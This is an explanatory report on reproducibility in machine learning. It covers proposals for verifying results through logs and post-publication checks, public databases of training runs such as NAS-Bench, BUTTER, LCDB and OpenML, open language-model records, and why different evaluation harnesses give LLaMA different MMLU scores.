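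For the metric check, one reviewer per paper would receive the model's outputs, the correct answers and the code that computes the score, preferably in an online notebook that needs no installation. The reviewer would make sure that nobody had removed difficult examples, then read the code, run it and compare the score with the one in the paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers on two sample scripts. The 35-line script took about 5 minutes. The longer one, which contained its own scoring method, took 45 minutes to an hour.

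They estimate that checking a whole paper would generally take less than an hour. This is only a rough guide because it is based on five people and two scripts, and a paper with several unusual metrics would take longer. The conference would publish a rating for each check next to the paper, such as "consistent", "inconclusive" or "inconsistent". Authors could decline to supply material if they gave a reason, such as private data.

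The invented paper from the first section would pass both checks. Its logs would show real training runs for A and B, and the scoring code would give 81.2% and 80.6% from the real outputs. The fault is in the script that sharpened the test pictures before B processed them. Hicsonmez and colleagues acknowledge that logs cannot rule out leakage or a manipulated dataset. Logs also cannot rule out a program that recognises each test example by its identifier and looks up the answer.

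A log of one run also cannot show how many others the team made. The team would have to provide logs only for the results it reports, so it could submit a genuine log of the best of 20 runs. To reveal the other 19, the software would have to send each run to the database as it starts, before anyone knows which will score best.

Authors can also forge logs and output files, and Hicsonmez and colleagues accept that AI now makes this easy. They reply that a forged file is clear evidence of misconduct, while someone who left out a detail can plead carelessness. An outsider could test whether a log is genuine by replaying part of the run, but would need the code, a checkpoint and one of the systems for exact repetition described earlier.

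One objection is that code is better evidence than logs. Hicsonmez and colleagues agree that releasing code, data and trained models is the most reliable option, but they offer logs for papers whose authors can't or won't do that. They also doubt that reviewers read the code they receive. Of the 74 submissions whose reviewing they oversaw at recent computer-vision conferences, 16 came with code. Only two of the 48 reviews of those 16 papers mentioned the code, both just to praise the effort.

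That is a small sample, and many reviewers in the much larger NeurIPS 2019 survey did look at code. Agents can also read submitted code, as they did at MLSys and STAI-X, so reviewers' lack of time is now a weaker reason to rely on logs. Logs remain most useful when authors withhold their code.

### Checks after publication

Peer reviewers have a deadline, and a full reproduction may take months. López-Moreno and colleagues therefore want journals and conference proceedings to accept checks of papers that those venues have already published. Researchers would choose a paper, try to reproduce its results and submit a report. The report would list the claims they tested, compare the old and new results, and give the hardware, software, seeds, range of hyperparameters and acceptable tolerance, so it would be a kind of run record.

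Reviewers would decide whether the evidence supports a badge on the original paper. Under ACM's terms, a rerun could earn a "reproduced" badge and a reimplementation a "replicated" badge. Each paper could receive at most one of each badge, which would encourage people to look beyond the most famous papers. If the report described a failure, the original authors could respond, and the journal would link any confirmed discrepancy to the paper. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot in which one journal invites checks of five to ten papers over six months.

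The plan would work best for cheap experiments, because only complete checks would earn a badge and SAI found in its tests that a full reproduction often costs thousands of dollars. Independence is also hard to verify. A person who claims a reimplementation would have to declare that they did not use the authors' code, and asking an AI agent to rewrite that code would not count as a reimplementation, but nobody else could confirm the declaration if the code is public.

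People could also submit fabricated checks. López-Moreno and colleagues would investigate the team behind a badge if the paper later proved irreproducible, but that requires someone to try reproducing it again. Even repeated honest checks would miss some errors. López-Moreno and colleagues cite a common benchmark for learning from graphs (networks of linked points) whose wrong values affected six years of research.

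A result can also be repeatable while the conclusion is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues cite "model collapse", the prediction that generative models will quickly get worse as they train on material produced by earlier models. The studies behind it, including one in *Nature*, trained each new model only on the previous model's output. When other researchers mixed real and generated data, they found little or no decline. Several of these researchers also worked on Schaeffer and colleagues' proposal, so they have a stake in the dispute. A complete run record would show what data each model was trained on, but people would still have to argue about whether that choice of data was realistic.

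Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to create a track for "refutations and critiques". Large machine-learning conferences, unlike journals, generally have no editors who can attach a correction to a published paper. A critic can submit to the main track, but reviewers may not care about the original paper or may have links to the team that wrote it. Critiques published elsewhere receive less attention. For example, one response to a well-known paper on misleading images has about 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises.

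In the proposed track, the conference would link each critique to the paper it criticises, and the original authors would take part in the review. Submissions would have to address a central claim, provide evidence that others can verify and avoid attacks on individuals. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a case in which critics refuted a method for making image classifiers harder to fool, but later found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. Because critics can also be wrong, they should supply run records as complete as those they expect from the people they criticise.

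The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which joins NeurIPS this year, does not go this far, but its organisers value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the new track as an experiment.

### Questions that need pooled records

Most researchers choose a hypothesis and then run experiments to test it. Blockeel and Vanschoren suggested first running a large number of varied experiments and storing them in a database, then testing each new hypothesis by searching the database. They demonstrated this with 54 classifiers and 86 public datasets, running about 250,000 experiments on a computer cluster in three weeks.

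One search revisited a 1993 claim by the computer scientist Robert Holte that very simple rules are almost as accurate as complex methods on most common datasets. Blockeel and Vanschoren compared OneR, which bases its prediction on a single attribute, with J48, which builds a decision tree that tests many attributes in a branching series. J48 was better by 17.95% on average, compared with 5.7% for a similar comparison in Holte's study.

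They then trained a decision tree on the database to learn which kinds of dataset favour J48. The number of classes was the most informative property. J48 did much better on datasets with at least five, because OneR can predict only as many classes as its chosen attribute has groups of values. Only one of Holte's 16 datasets had more than five classes. When Vanschoren and colleagues later restricted the search to datasets available at the time of the earlier studies, J48's lead was much smaller. Holte's measurements were sound, but his conclusion did not hold for datasets with many classes.

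Other searches found conditions that a smaller study could easily miss. On a dataset of printed letters, logistic regression beat a decision tree with few training examples, but the tree overtook it as the number grew. A paper that tested only one amount of data would have reported just one of these rankings.

When Vanschoren and colleagues added trees to random forests, which predict by majority vote among many decision trees, performance usually improved and then levelled off somewhere between 33 and 101 trees. On one dataset with two classes, adding trees made the results worse because each tree was right less than half the time. If three independent trees are each right 45% of the time, their majority is right only 42.5% of the time.

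This approach needs far more runs than an ordinary paper uses. To measure the effect of a parameter with v possible values while everything else varies at random, Blockeel and Vanschoren allow about 100 runs per value, or 100v runs. By their estimate, detecting how n parameters act together takes 100vⁿ runs, which is 800,000 for three parameters with 20 values each. A researcher who keeps everything else constant can study one such parameter with 20 runs, but learns nothing about whether the effect holds under other settings.

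Blockeel and Vanschoren considered 800,000 runs feasible for fast algorithms, and they expected repeated use to make up for the cost. The same number of neural network runs would cost $1.6 million, at one hour per run and the $2 an hour that *RECLAIM* paid for an H100. The widest grid in the *rig training logs* has 75 runs, with only three seeds for each combination of five batch sizes and five learning rates. Each batch size therefore has 15 runs.

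Pooled records could also save work. Vanschoren and colleagues point out that a team with a new method could download results for older ones instead of running them again. The original authors usually know best how to tune their own methods, so using their results should make weak baselines less common. Reusing a stored baseline is safe only if it was run with the same data, tuning budget and hardware as the new method, which is another reason to record all three. A database can also keep negative results that nobody would publish.

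Selection remains a problem inside a database. To rank algorithms across all datasets, Vanschoren and colleagues used each algorithm's best score because they had no separate data for choosing parameters. They warn that these scores may be too optimistic, and they limited the effect by including only settings close to the defaults. This is the best-of-k problem again, since an algorithm with more stored settings has more chances to score well. But if the database contains every run, readers can count the tries and correct for them, which they can't do with a paper that reports only the best result.

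A faulty program can also spoil many searches at once. Vanschoren and colleagues suggest labelling each result to show whether others have confirmed or disputed it, as some online platforms in other sciences do. The checks that López-Moreno and colleagues propose could supply such labels.

By 2012 the database held more than 650,000 experiments, but one group had designed and run them all, using the same software and the same way of dividing the data. The searches therefore show how much people can learn from a planned grid. They are weaker evidence for the value of a database to which many laboratories contribute, because differences between laboratories would be mixed up with differences between methods.

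### Who will supply the records

Vanschoren and colleagues took their model from other sciences. Biologists who use microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, agreed on the minimum information that each experiment must include and on a common file format and vocabulary. Major journals made submission to a public database a condition of publication. The biologists still had to write part of each description by hand, but in machine learning the program that runs an experiment can also record it. Vanschoren and colleagues wrote an extension to Weka that exported every experiment automatically, and they hoped that a few popular tools would offer the same feature.

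Hicsonmez and colleagues note that most teams already keep logs for their own use, in programs such as TensorBoard, MLflow and Weights & Biases. The difficulty, then, is getting people to share all of them.

In 2026 the computer-vision conference CVPR required every submission to include a form about computing, but only the hardware section, which took about five minutes, was mandatory. The optional sections, which Lundqvist (2026) reproduces in the supplement to a workshop paper, asked how many configurations the team tried in its hyperparameter search and how much time it spent on failed experiments. Readers need these numbers to correct for selection. Authors could also upload anonymised logs, and CVPR offered awards and a prominent place on its website to papers that reported their computing well.

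However, CVPR collects the logs to calculate computing costs and shows the forms only to the programme chairs, so reviewers can't use them to check results. The scheme, which CVPR (2026) calls experimental, requires a little information from everyone but makes the most revealing fields optional. People with many failed attempts have the strongest reason to leave those fields blank, so an average of the completed forms would probably understate how much searching a typical result took.

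Companies that withhold code to slow down their rivals would also have a motive to withhold logs. Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that logs, unlike code, raise hardly any issues of privacy, licensing or security, which is plausible for a university team working with public data. But the proposal would have the conference publish the logs of accepted papers, and the fields they list include the number of parameters, the amount of computation and the training settings, all of which a competitor could use.

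For private data, Vanschoren and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a local database and publish only general properties of the dataset, such as its size. Alternatively, a trusted server could run other people's algorithms on the data without releasing it. Hicsonmez and colleagues consider a similar server that would run companies' private code and check it for hard-coded answers, but conclude that it would be too expensive and complicated to operate in the near future.

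Another obstacle is credit, because conferences reward novelty and a reproduction is not meant to be novel. The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge have spent eight years trying to get credit for such work. They first published its reports in ReScience, a journal for reproductions, then moved in 2023 to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which is more prestigious in the field. They held their own conference at Princeton in 2025 and joined NeurIPS a year later. López-Moreno and colleagues hope that hiring committees will count verification badges in a candidate's favour.

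These measures mainly reward people who check other people's results. Someone who uploads 300 ordinary runs for others to reuse gets no badge and no paper, although a contributed database depends on such people. Vanschoren and colleagues mention greater visibility as a benefit, since users searching the database might discover new algorithms. That helps people who invent methods more than those who supply routine or failed runs. Journals solved the problem in biology by refusing to publish papers without the data, but the major machine-learning conferences have no comparable rule for complete run records.

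López-Moreno and colleagues cite evidence that ACM's badge for making materials available was associated with better long-term availability, but that having a committee evaluate those materials did not generally make papers more visible. Some researchers instead apply pressure by refusing to compare their work with any paper that has no code, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. A similar refusal to use results without run records would require nothing of conferences, but it would exclude many of the strongest commercial models.

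Somebody also has to maintain the database. Storage is the smaller burden, since the complete logs of the 12 largest models in the *rig training logs* take up only 138 megabytes. People have to correct errors, update formats and decide which results to trust, and they may stop when their employer loses interest, as happened with the results site Papers with Code. López-Moreno and colleagues would give the job to journals and proceedings, which usually outlast company projects and conference organising committees. This would give editors more work and might require dedicated reproducibility editors.

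Old files can also become unreadable. The rig developer uses a compact format about 21 times smaller than the plain text files it replaced, but people need the developer's software or a description of the format to read it. Hugging Face, which hosts the logs, can't display them in its standard viewer because the dataset mixes several kinds of file.

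## Databases of training runs: planned grids and contributed runs

Public databases of training runs come in two kinds. In a planned grid, one team decides what to run before it sees any results, trains every configuration by the same procedure and publishes them all. In a contributed database, many people upload runs that they made for their own purposes.

Two settings are easier to compare in a planned grid than in a contributed database. Suppose the stored runs with setting P average 90% accuracy and those with setting Q average 85%. In a planned grid, P and Q ran on the same datasets under the same conditions, so P is better than Q under those conditions unless the gap comes from chance. In a contributed database, the gap could also arise because people used P mainly on easy datasets, tuned it more, or uploaded only the runs that went well. But a grid's results hold only for the conditions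 its team chose, and no team can test very many.

### Searching without training

In neural architecture search, a program proposes an architecture, trains it, and uses the score to decide what to propose next. Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *NAS-Bench-101* that some of these searches took months of computing. Researchers also tested them with different training procedures and sets of architectures, so it was hard to tell whether a good result came from the search method. Ying and colleagues therefore trained every architecture in a fixed set and published the results for anyone to look up.

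To keep the number of networks small enough to train them all, NAS-Bench-101 varies only the cell, a building block that each network repeats nine times. A cell is a graph with at most seven points, including its input and output, and at most nine connections. Each inner point performs one of three operations. A 3×3 convolution takes weighted sums over patches of nine pixels, a 1×1 convolution works on one position at a time, and 3×3 max-pooling keeps the largest of nine values. With 21 possible connections and three choices at each of five inner points, there are 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, ways to write down a cell. Removing invalid cells and those that duplicate another cell's computation leaves about 423,000.

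The team trained each architecture on CIFAR-10 for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, with three different sets of initial weights for each length. The runs, about 5 million in total, took more than 100 years of computing time on Google's TPU chips. The table lists each run's training, validation and test accuracy, training time and number of parameters.

In a simulated search, the search program proposes a cell and looks up its result after 108 epochs. The lookup returns the validation accuracy and training time of one of the three stored runs, chosen at random to imitate the variation between training runs. This takes milliseconds, but the simulation adds the recorded time, roughly 2,000 seconds, to a clock. With a budget of 50,000 seconds, the search ends after about 25 cells.

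The researcher then looks up the average test accuracy of the cell with the best validation score. If that is the cell modelled on ResNet, a well-known network designed by hand, the accuracy is 93.12%. The best cell in the table averages 94.32%, so the search's regret, the gap between the two, is 1.20 percentage points. Without the table, nobody could calculate the regret, because nobody would know how accurate the best cell is.

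Ying and colleagues used the table to run several search methods 500 times each, which would have taken more than 900 TPU-years without it. The three best methods reached the final result of random search about five times faster. But every method's final regret varied by about a factor of ten between repeated searches, so running each method only once could easily have produced the wrong ranking.

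The table also shows how single design choices affect accuracy. Replacing a 3×3 convolution with a 1×1 convolution lowers validation accuracy by 1.16 points on average, and replacing it with max-pooling lowers accuracy by 1.99 points. But some of the best cells contain max-pooling, so these averages don't apply to every architecture.

All the architectures share one set of hyperparameters, which the team chose because it worked well on average for 50 random cells. A cell that needs an unusual learning rate will look worse than it is. To see how much this matters, Ying and colleagues used a smaller database in which they had trained every combination of architecture and hyperparameters. Ranking the architectures with shared settings gave nearly the same order as tuning each one separately, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the smaller database has only 144 architectures, all simple fully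 connected networks.

The table does not suit search methods that train one large network containing all the candidates, since these never train a candidate on its own. *NAS-Bench-201* (2020) introduced a smaller set that also suits these methods. Its cells have four points joined by six connections, each with one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The team trained them on three image datasets instead of one and recorded the loss and accuracy at every epoch. *NATS-Bench* (2020) added a separate set that varies the size of the layers instead of how they connect.

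### Grids with more datasets

Three other planned grids use simpler models, which take little enough compute to train on many more datasets. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory released *BUTTER* (Tripp, Perr-Sauer and colleagues, 2022) and described a larger version in *The BUTTER Zone* (2022). *LCBench* comes from automl, a research group in Freiburg and Hannover. Yan, Mohr and Viering rebuilt and enlarged the third grid, the Learning Curves Database, in *LCDB 1.1* (2025).

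| Database | Models | What varies | Datasets | Runs of each configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-101 | Image classifiers | 423,624 architectures | 1 | 3 at each of four training lengths |
| LCBench | Fully connected networks | 2,000 random settings of seven hyperparameters | 35 | 1 |
| BUTTER, first release | Fully connected networks | 178,000 combinations of dataset, architecture and hyperparameters | 13 | 20 on average |
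| BUTTER, larger version | Fully connected networks | 483,000 such combinations | 13 | 24 on average |
| LCDB 1.1 | 28 learning algorithms | Amount of training data and scaling of the inputs | 265 | 25 at each amount |

BUTTER is a database of training runs of fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer receives the output of every unit in the layer before. Its first release contains 3.55 million runs, which took 5,448 years of processor-core time and 17.8 years of GPU time. The larger version contains 11.2 million runs, which took about 11,000 years of processor-core time and 72.3 years of GPU time.

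Even that budget does not cover every combination. The 13 datasets, 8 network shapes, 14 depths and 23 sizes alone give 33,488 combinations. Adding the 4 learning rates, 6 batch sizes and 4 levels of label noise (deliberately wrong answers in the training data) would raise that to 3.2 million, each needing 10 to 30 runs. Tripp and colleagues instead ran a series of sweeps, each varying some settings and holding others fixed. The sweep over batch size has no label noise, and the sweep over label noise uses one batch size, so the data cannot show how the two interact.

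In the main sweep, network size mattered most. Larger networks did better, even when they already had more than enough parameters to fit the training data, though each increase in size helped less than the one before. The best depth ranged from three to seven layers. The shape of the network, such as whether the layers narrow towards the end, hardly mattered, although deep and very narrow networks did badly.

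These results use each run's lowest test loss at any epoch, usually out of 3,000. This selects on test data and favours configurations whose loss fluctuates, because they have more chances to reach a low value by luck. The database stores the loss at every epoch, so other people can apply a different rule, such as taking the last epoch. They cannot choose the epoch on separate validation data, because Tripp and colleagues split each dataset only into training and test sets.

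LCBench is a planned database, but it uses 2,000 randomly drawn configurations rather than a regular grid. A grid with three values for each of the seven hyperparameters would need about as many runs per dataset (3⁷ = 2,187) but would test only three learning rates, while the random draw tests 2,000. Every configuration ran on all 35 datasets, so comparisons between datasets remain fair. Each ran only once per dataset, so the database gives no estimate of the variation between seeds.

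The stored curves allow a finer simulation than a table of final scores. A query specifies a dataset, a configuration and a quantity such as the training loss, and returns that quantity at each of the 50 epochs. A simulated search can read ten epochs, give up on the configuration and count only the training time for those ten. *Cost-Sensitive Freeze-thaw Bayesian Optimization for Efficient Hyperparameter Tuning* (2025) uses LCBench this way to test a method that pauses runs and resumes the promising ones. The logs also include gradient statistics for each layer, which help explain why a run went wrong. Software engineers have also built databases of deliberately broken runs, planting known faults in training programs so that others can test tools for diagnosing them.

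LCBench's creators built it to help design a program that tunes neural networks automatically. According to *Auto-PyTorch Tabular* (2020), most of what they learned from LCBench's small range of configurations carried over to the larger range that the program searches. For most grids, there is weaker evidence that the results apply outside the conditions tested.

People who reuse these databases should take the limits of the search space from the stored configurations, because written descriptions disagree. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), which tests search methods on the NAS-Bench tables, says NAS-Bench-101's cells have up to nine nodes and seven edges, but the true limits are seven nodes and nine edges. LCBench's page gives the number of layers as one to four, while the study of pausing and resuming runs gives it as one to five.

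### Curves that get worse with more data

Each curve in the Learning Curves Database shows how the error rate changes with the amount of training data, rather than with time during one run. Researchers often assume that such curves are monotone (the error never rises as the data grows) and convex (each further example helps less than the last). Yan and colleagues tested both assumptions. They trained each algorithm on 16 examples, then 18, 20, 21, 23 and so on, doubling the amount every eight steps, and repeated the training at each amount with 25 different divisions of the data.

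About 14% of the curves broke at least one of the two assumptions. TU Delft's *Learning Curves Database 1.1* (2025), the data's download page, gives about 15% and mentions several newer learning algorithms. Both figures include some curves that don't get worse with more data, such as a curve that stays flat and then suddenly improves, which is not convex.

Yan and colleagues looked for the largest rise in error between any two amounts of data and divided the significance threshold by the number of possible pairs. A curve with 50 points has 1,225 pairs, so a 5% threshold becomes 0.004%. The test was strict and probably missed some real violations.

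The overall percentage depends heavily on which algorithms the team included. An assumption failed on 1.5% of the curves for decision trees and 3.0% for random forests, compared with 27.9% for a standard neural network and 58.1% for one type of support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The 12 steadiest algorithms average about 4%. A team that had tested only those could have accurately reported that almost all the learning curves in its database were well behaved.

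Felix Mohr, who also worked on the new version, led an earlier one that found the large majority of curves to be well behaved. A rate of 14% is consistent with this but almost twice the earlier estimates. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the older analysis comparing only neighbouring points, which missed slow rises. The older database also had a quarter as many points per curve.

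The older records also had faults. The first version was announced with 246 datasets but had results for only 196, and nobody had recorded why values were missing. The program that filled gaps in the input data had used the test examples, a mild form of leakage. Version 1.1 is available both with and without this leakage. Results are missing for 4% of its entries, and the database keeps the error message for each failure.

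Successive halving, a common method for saving computing, trains many candidates on a little data, discards the worst and gives the rest more. If two candidates' learning curves cross, it may discard the one that would have done better with more data. Yan and colleagues found that crossing curves make this kind of selection harder.

### One upload to OpenML

The database of more than 650,000 experiments that Vanschoren and colleagues described in 2012 is no longer accessible at its published address, according to Maia, de Amorim and colleagues (2025), in *PIPES*. It led to OpenML, a public platform to which anyone can upload. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2025), in *OpenML*, look back on its first decade. They divide an experiment into four units:

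- A dataset is usually a table of rows and columns, with a description of its contents, author and licence.
- A task specifies what to predict from a dataset and how to divide the data into training and test parts. One dataset can have many tasks.
- A flow is an algorithm or script, with its hyperparameters and the software it needs.
- A run is the result of applying a flow to a task. It includes the predictions, the hyperparameter values and sometimes the computing time.

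A 2020 OpenML tutorial walks through uploading a run. The user installs a library, enters a personal key and defines a small PyTorch network for recognising handwritten digits. The library then downloads task 3573, which contains the images and their split into training and test sets. One command trains the network on the user's computer and collects its predictions. A second publishes the run and prints the address of its page. OpenML's server calculates the accuracy and other measures from the uploaded predictions.

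This last step automates what Hicsonmez and colleagues want reviewers to do by hand. The published score always matches the predictions, and everyone who attempts a task uses the same test examples. But the server does not monitor the training, and the user's computer holds the correct answers to the test examples, so leakage is possible. Bischl and colleagues warn about leakage and about users who try many seeds and keep the one with the highest accuracy.

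A copy of OpenML's front page from 2024 or earlier lists 10.1 million runs, 17,900 flows, 261,500 tasks and 5,600 datasets. In July 2026, OpenML's new site still gave the number of runs only as more than 10 million. It also advertised over 500,000 datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the 5,866 that Maia and colleagues reported in 2025.

### Who uploads, and what

Bischl and colleagues read 1,528 papers that cite OpenML and recorded how each had used it. Datasets were by far the most used part of OpenML, used in 73.8% of the papers. Only 4.3% used other people's stored results, and 27 papers (1.8%) uploaded their own. About three quarters of those 27 had a core member of the OpenML team among their authors, which leaves about seven papers from outsiders in ten years.

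These counts miss people who upload runs without writing a paper that cites OpenML, but they are still the best available evidence on whether researchers will supply run records, and they are discouraging. Bischl and colleagues blame weak incentives and the work of linking each run to a registered task and flow before uploading it, which they found was too much for many researchers.

People upload far more runs of some methods than of others. Maia and colleagues examined 6.7 million classification runs made with scikit-learn, a popular Python library. A few classifiers appear more than 100,000 times each, but most appear fewer than 1,000 times. Many algorithms work better if the input columns are first rescaled to a similar range. One rescaling method appears about a million times, and each of the others fewer than 1,000. One of these rarer methods, PowerTransformer, appears fewer than ten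 times, always on the same dataset, so nobody could tell from those runs whether it is a good method or the dataset is an easy one.

Gaps in the records are also ambiguous. Only 47% of the pipelines (sequences of processing steps that end in a classifier) include any data preparation. Some users may have skipped it, while others may have prepared the data on their own computers before the recorded part began. Maia and colleagues suspect that unrecorded preparation explains much of the gap, but the records are not enough to confirm this.

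PIPES is a planned grid built to fill gaps in OpenML's contributed runs. It combines 2 ways of handling missing values, 3 of encoding categories, 7 of rescaling, 14 of transforming or selecting columns and 16 classifiers, which makes 9,408 pipelines. It stores the results of running every pipeline on 300 datasets, including error messages. For one classifier, the best PIPES pipeline was more accurate than the best OpenML pipeline on 180 of 192 shared datasets and less accurate on 3. Average accuracy was 84.0% for PIPES and 73.5% for OpenML.

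A gap of ten points suggests that OpenML's users left many good combinations untried. Part of the gap may come from the best-of-k effect, because PIPES offers up to 588 combinations for that classifier on every dataset. If Maia and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best combination and to compare it, its score is too high. PIPES is also incomplete, because it runs every algorithm with only its default hyperparameters.

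The datasets on OpenML are less varied than their number suggests. Maia and colleagues began with 1,248 datasets that met their size limits and removed 867 that were copies under other names or belonged to the same family as another dataset. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a comparison of programs that choose and tune models automatically, used 513 OpenML tasks without removing duplicates. Because 67 dataset names appeared more than once, a method that suits one of those datasets gets credit for it more than once.

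Anyone can upload a dataset to OpenML without formal review beforehand. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) proposes that OpenML mark some tasks as verified, starting with those in carefully chosen benchmarks, because checking every dataset would take too much work. OpenML already lets people group tasks into benchmark suites and runs into studies, so a team can keep a systematic set of runs together and others can analyse it as a planned grid inside the contributed database. Bischl and colleagues mention one such exploration of hyperparameters. They also report that the findings of their own analyses depended heavily on how people had chosen the tasks, algorithms and hyperparameters.

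Keeping old runs repeatable has also proved hard. Newer versions of a software library often cannot load an old flow. For a time, the OpenML team kept its servers compatible with all earlier software so that old experiments could still fetch their data. This became too much work for a project that relies mainly on volunteers. Most of the core contributors are doctoral students and academics, and universities provide the servers. Bischl and colleagues now describe the platform as a step towards reproducibility, not a guarantee of it.

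### How much stored results vary

OpenML gives everyone the same division of the data, which makes runs comparable, but another division might produce a different ranking. Tsay, Bartezzaghi and colleagues (2022) investigated this at IBM Research in *Enabling Reproducibility and Meta-Learning Through a Lifelong Database of Experiments (LDE)*. Their software automatically records experiments as people work, including which rows were used for training and testing. To demonstrate it, they reran part of a 2018 study by other researchers that had tried many pipelines on 553 OpenML datasets. Only 409 of the datasets were available when they collected them.

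The experiments combined one way of preparing the data with 10 learning algorithms and another with 11, which made 21 pipelines, and tried 50 hyperparameter settings for each. Each experiment ran nine times. Five runs used different divisions of the data, always with 80% for training, and the other four repeated the first division exactly. The database contains 1,690,632 successful runs of 187,848 experiments.

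Tsay and colleagues then ranked the pipelines and settings for each dataset and tested whether the rankings differed by more than chance.

| Rankings compared | Share of datasets with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Five different divisions of the data | 95.5–100% |
| Five repeats on the same division | 0.3–2.0% |
| The 2018 study and the new runs | 86–94% |

The ranges cover rankings of the top 10, 20, 50 or 100 pipelines or settings. The 2018 study reported its 80–20 split but not which rows went into each part. A different assignment of rows could by itself explain why its rankings differ from the new ones. Bouthillier and colleagues also found that redrawing the data mattered most.

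The tiny effect of exact repeats would not hold for deep learning. Most of the 21 pipelines use classical algorithms, several of which always give the same result on the same data, whereas neural networks give results that vary from run to run. A statistically significant difference between rankings may also be small in practice, since the test does not measure how far apart the best pipelines are.

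Tsay and colleagues built two programs that recommend a pipeline for a new dataset based on stored results. Both made better recommendations when they used the average of all the runs of each experiment instead of a single run. A database that keeps only one run per configuration, as LCBench does, gives such programs noisier information.

### Open records of language models

A grid of thousands of runs is impractical for large language models, so the public records consist of many runs of small models or a few runs of larger ones. The *rig training logs* cover 342 runs of small models by one developer. Three projects have published detailed records of larger models.

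EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released the Pythia language models in 2023. They come in eight main sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained each size on two versions of the same text collection, one with duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version saw the same text in the same order. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the initial weights, ten from the first 512 steps, and one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Pythia is in effect a small planned grid, although each configuration originally had only one run. In 2025 a follow-up, PolyPythias, added nine seeds at each of five sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters, so researchers can now estimate the variation between seeds at those sizes, but not for the larger models.

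The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, began its OLMo series in 2024 with a 7-billion-parameter model. It published the training data, code and logs, along with more than 500 checkpoints. Olmo 3, released in November 2025, has versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Its public data and checkpoints also cover the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason.

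Researchers at Marin, a project led from Stanford University, describe experiments publicly before starting them, and anyone can watch the logs during the runs. In principle, this reveals failed attempts that could be left out of a log submitted with a finished paper. When the loss of Marin's 32-billion-parameter model kept jumping in 2025, the team changed the architecture partway through training, and its public account includes the fixes that had already failed.

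An outsider can use records like these to examine the training text, find the step at which a run became unstable and continue training from a nearby checkpoint. The records are much less useful for comparing designs, because Olmo and Marin models differ in data, architecture and length of training all at once, and each large model comes from a single run.

The records are also scattered. Logging with tools such as Weights & Biases and MLflow takes only a few extra lines of code. Bischl and colleagues consider this much more practical than registering tasks and flows with OpenML, but they note that none of these tools has a popular public hub for sharing logs. Anyone comparing runs from several projects has to find each log and convert it to a common format.

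The largest gap in these databases is the work of the leading companies. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, training data and computing power from its 2023 report, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the training logs of their strongest models. Companies that release weights usually keep the data and logs private. Outsiders can use the weights to test the finished model, but not to learn how many runs failed or how widely the company searched for good hyperparameters. The companies also compare designs on smaller models before a large run. Those comparisons are probably the closest thing to a planned grid for modern language models, but outsiders seldom see more than a few charts of them.

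## Databases of benchmark results, and why scores with the same name differ

Companies that keep their training logs private still publish benchmark scores, and outsiders can test many of the finished models. Several projects have tried to collect these scores in shared databases. The main difficulty is that two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely because they were measured with different evaluation harnesses, the software that gives a model the benchmark's questions and computes its score.

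### Two scores for LLaMA

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models. Meta reported that the largest, with 65 billion parameters, scored about 63% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects with four options per question. When Hugging Face tested the same model for its Open LLM Leaderboard, it scored 48.8%.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes three programs that people were using to run MMLU. The Berkeley team that created the test wrote the original, which Meta adapted. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) wrote another for HELM, its collection of benchmarks. EleutherAI wrote the third, the LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

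All three programs show the model five solved examples before each question, and their prompts are almost the same. HELM and EleutherAI's harness put "Question:" before the question. The harness also puts "Choices:" before the options and leaves out the opening line that names the subject.

The programs differ more in how they decide which answer the model has chosen. In an invented example, the correct answer is C. After reading the prompt, the model gives a 35% probability to the irrelevant word "Zygote" as the next token, 20% to the letter C and 10% to B. A and D are less likely than B by every measure. The early harness scored the whole answer by multiplying the probability of the letter by the probabilities of all the tokens in the text after it. Suppose this product is 0.002 for C, whose text is long, and 0.005 for B, whose text is short.

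| Scoring rule | Comparison | Answer chosen | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | Probabilities of the four letters | C | Right |
| HELM | Most probable token of any kind | "Zygote" | Wrong |
| Early LM Evaluation Harness | Probabilities of the four full answers | B | Wrong |
| The same, adjusted for length | Average log probability per token | C | Right |

The last rule adjusts for length because the probability of a longer answer is a product of more factors and so tends to be smaller. If C has eight tokens and B has four, their average log-probabilities per token are ln 0.002 / 8 = −0.78 and ln 0.005 / 4 = −1.32, so C scores higher.

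Hugging Face ran eight models through all three programs, with these results in per cent.

| Model | HELM | LM Evaluation Harness, January 2023 | Original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.7 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.3 | 45.7 | 58.4 |
| Falcon 40B | 57.1 | 52.7 | 55.8 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 47.0 |
| LLaMA 7B | 33.9 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| RedPajama 7B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 26.9 |
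| GPT-NeoX 20B | 25.6 | 33.3 | 26.2 |

Scores from HELM and the original program are within about 2.5 points of each other, although their prompts differ slightly, so most of the gap between them and the early harness probably comes from the harness scoring full answers instead of letters. No fixed correction would convert one column into another, because the early harness gave the strong models lower scores and the weakest ones higher scores than the other two programs did. It also ranked Falcon 40B first, while the other two ranked LLaMA 65B first.

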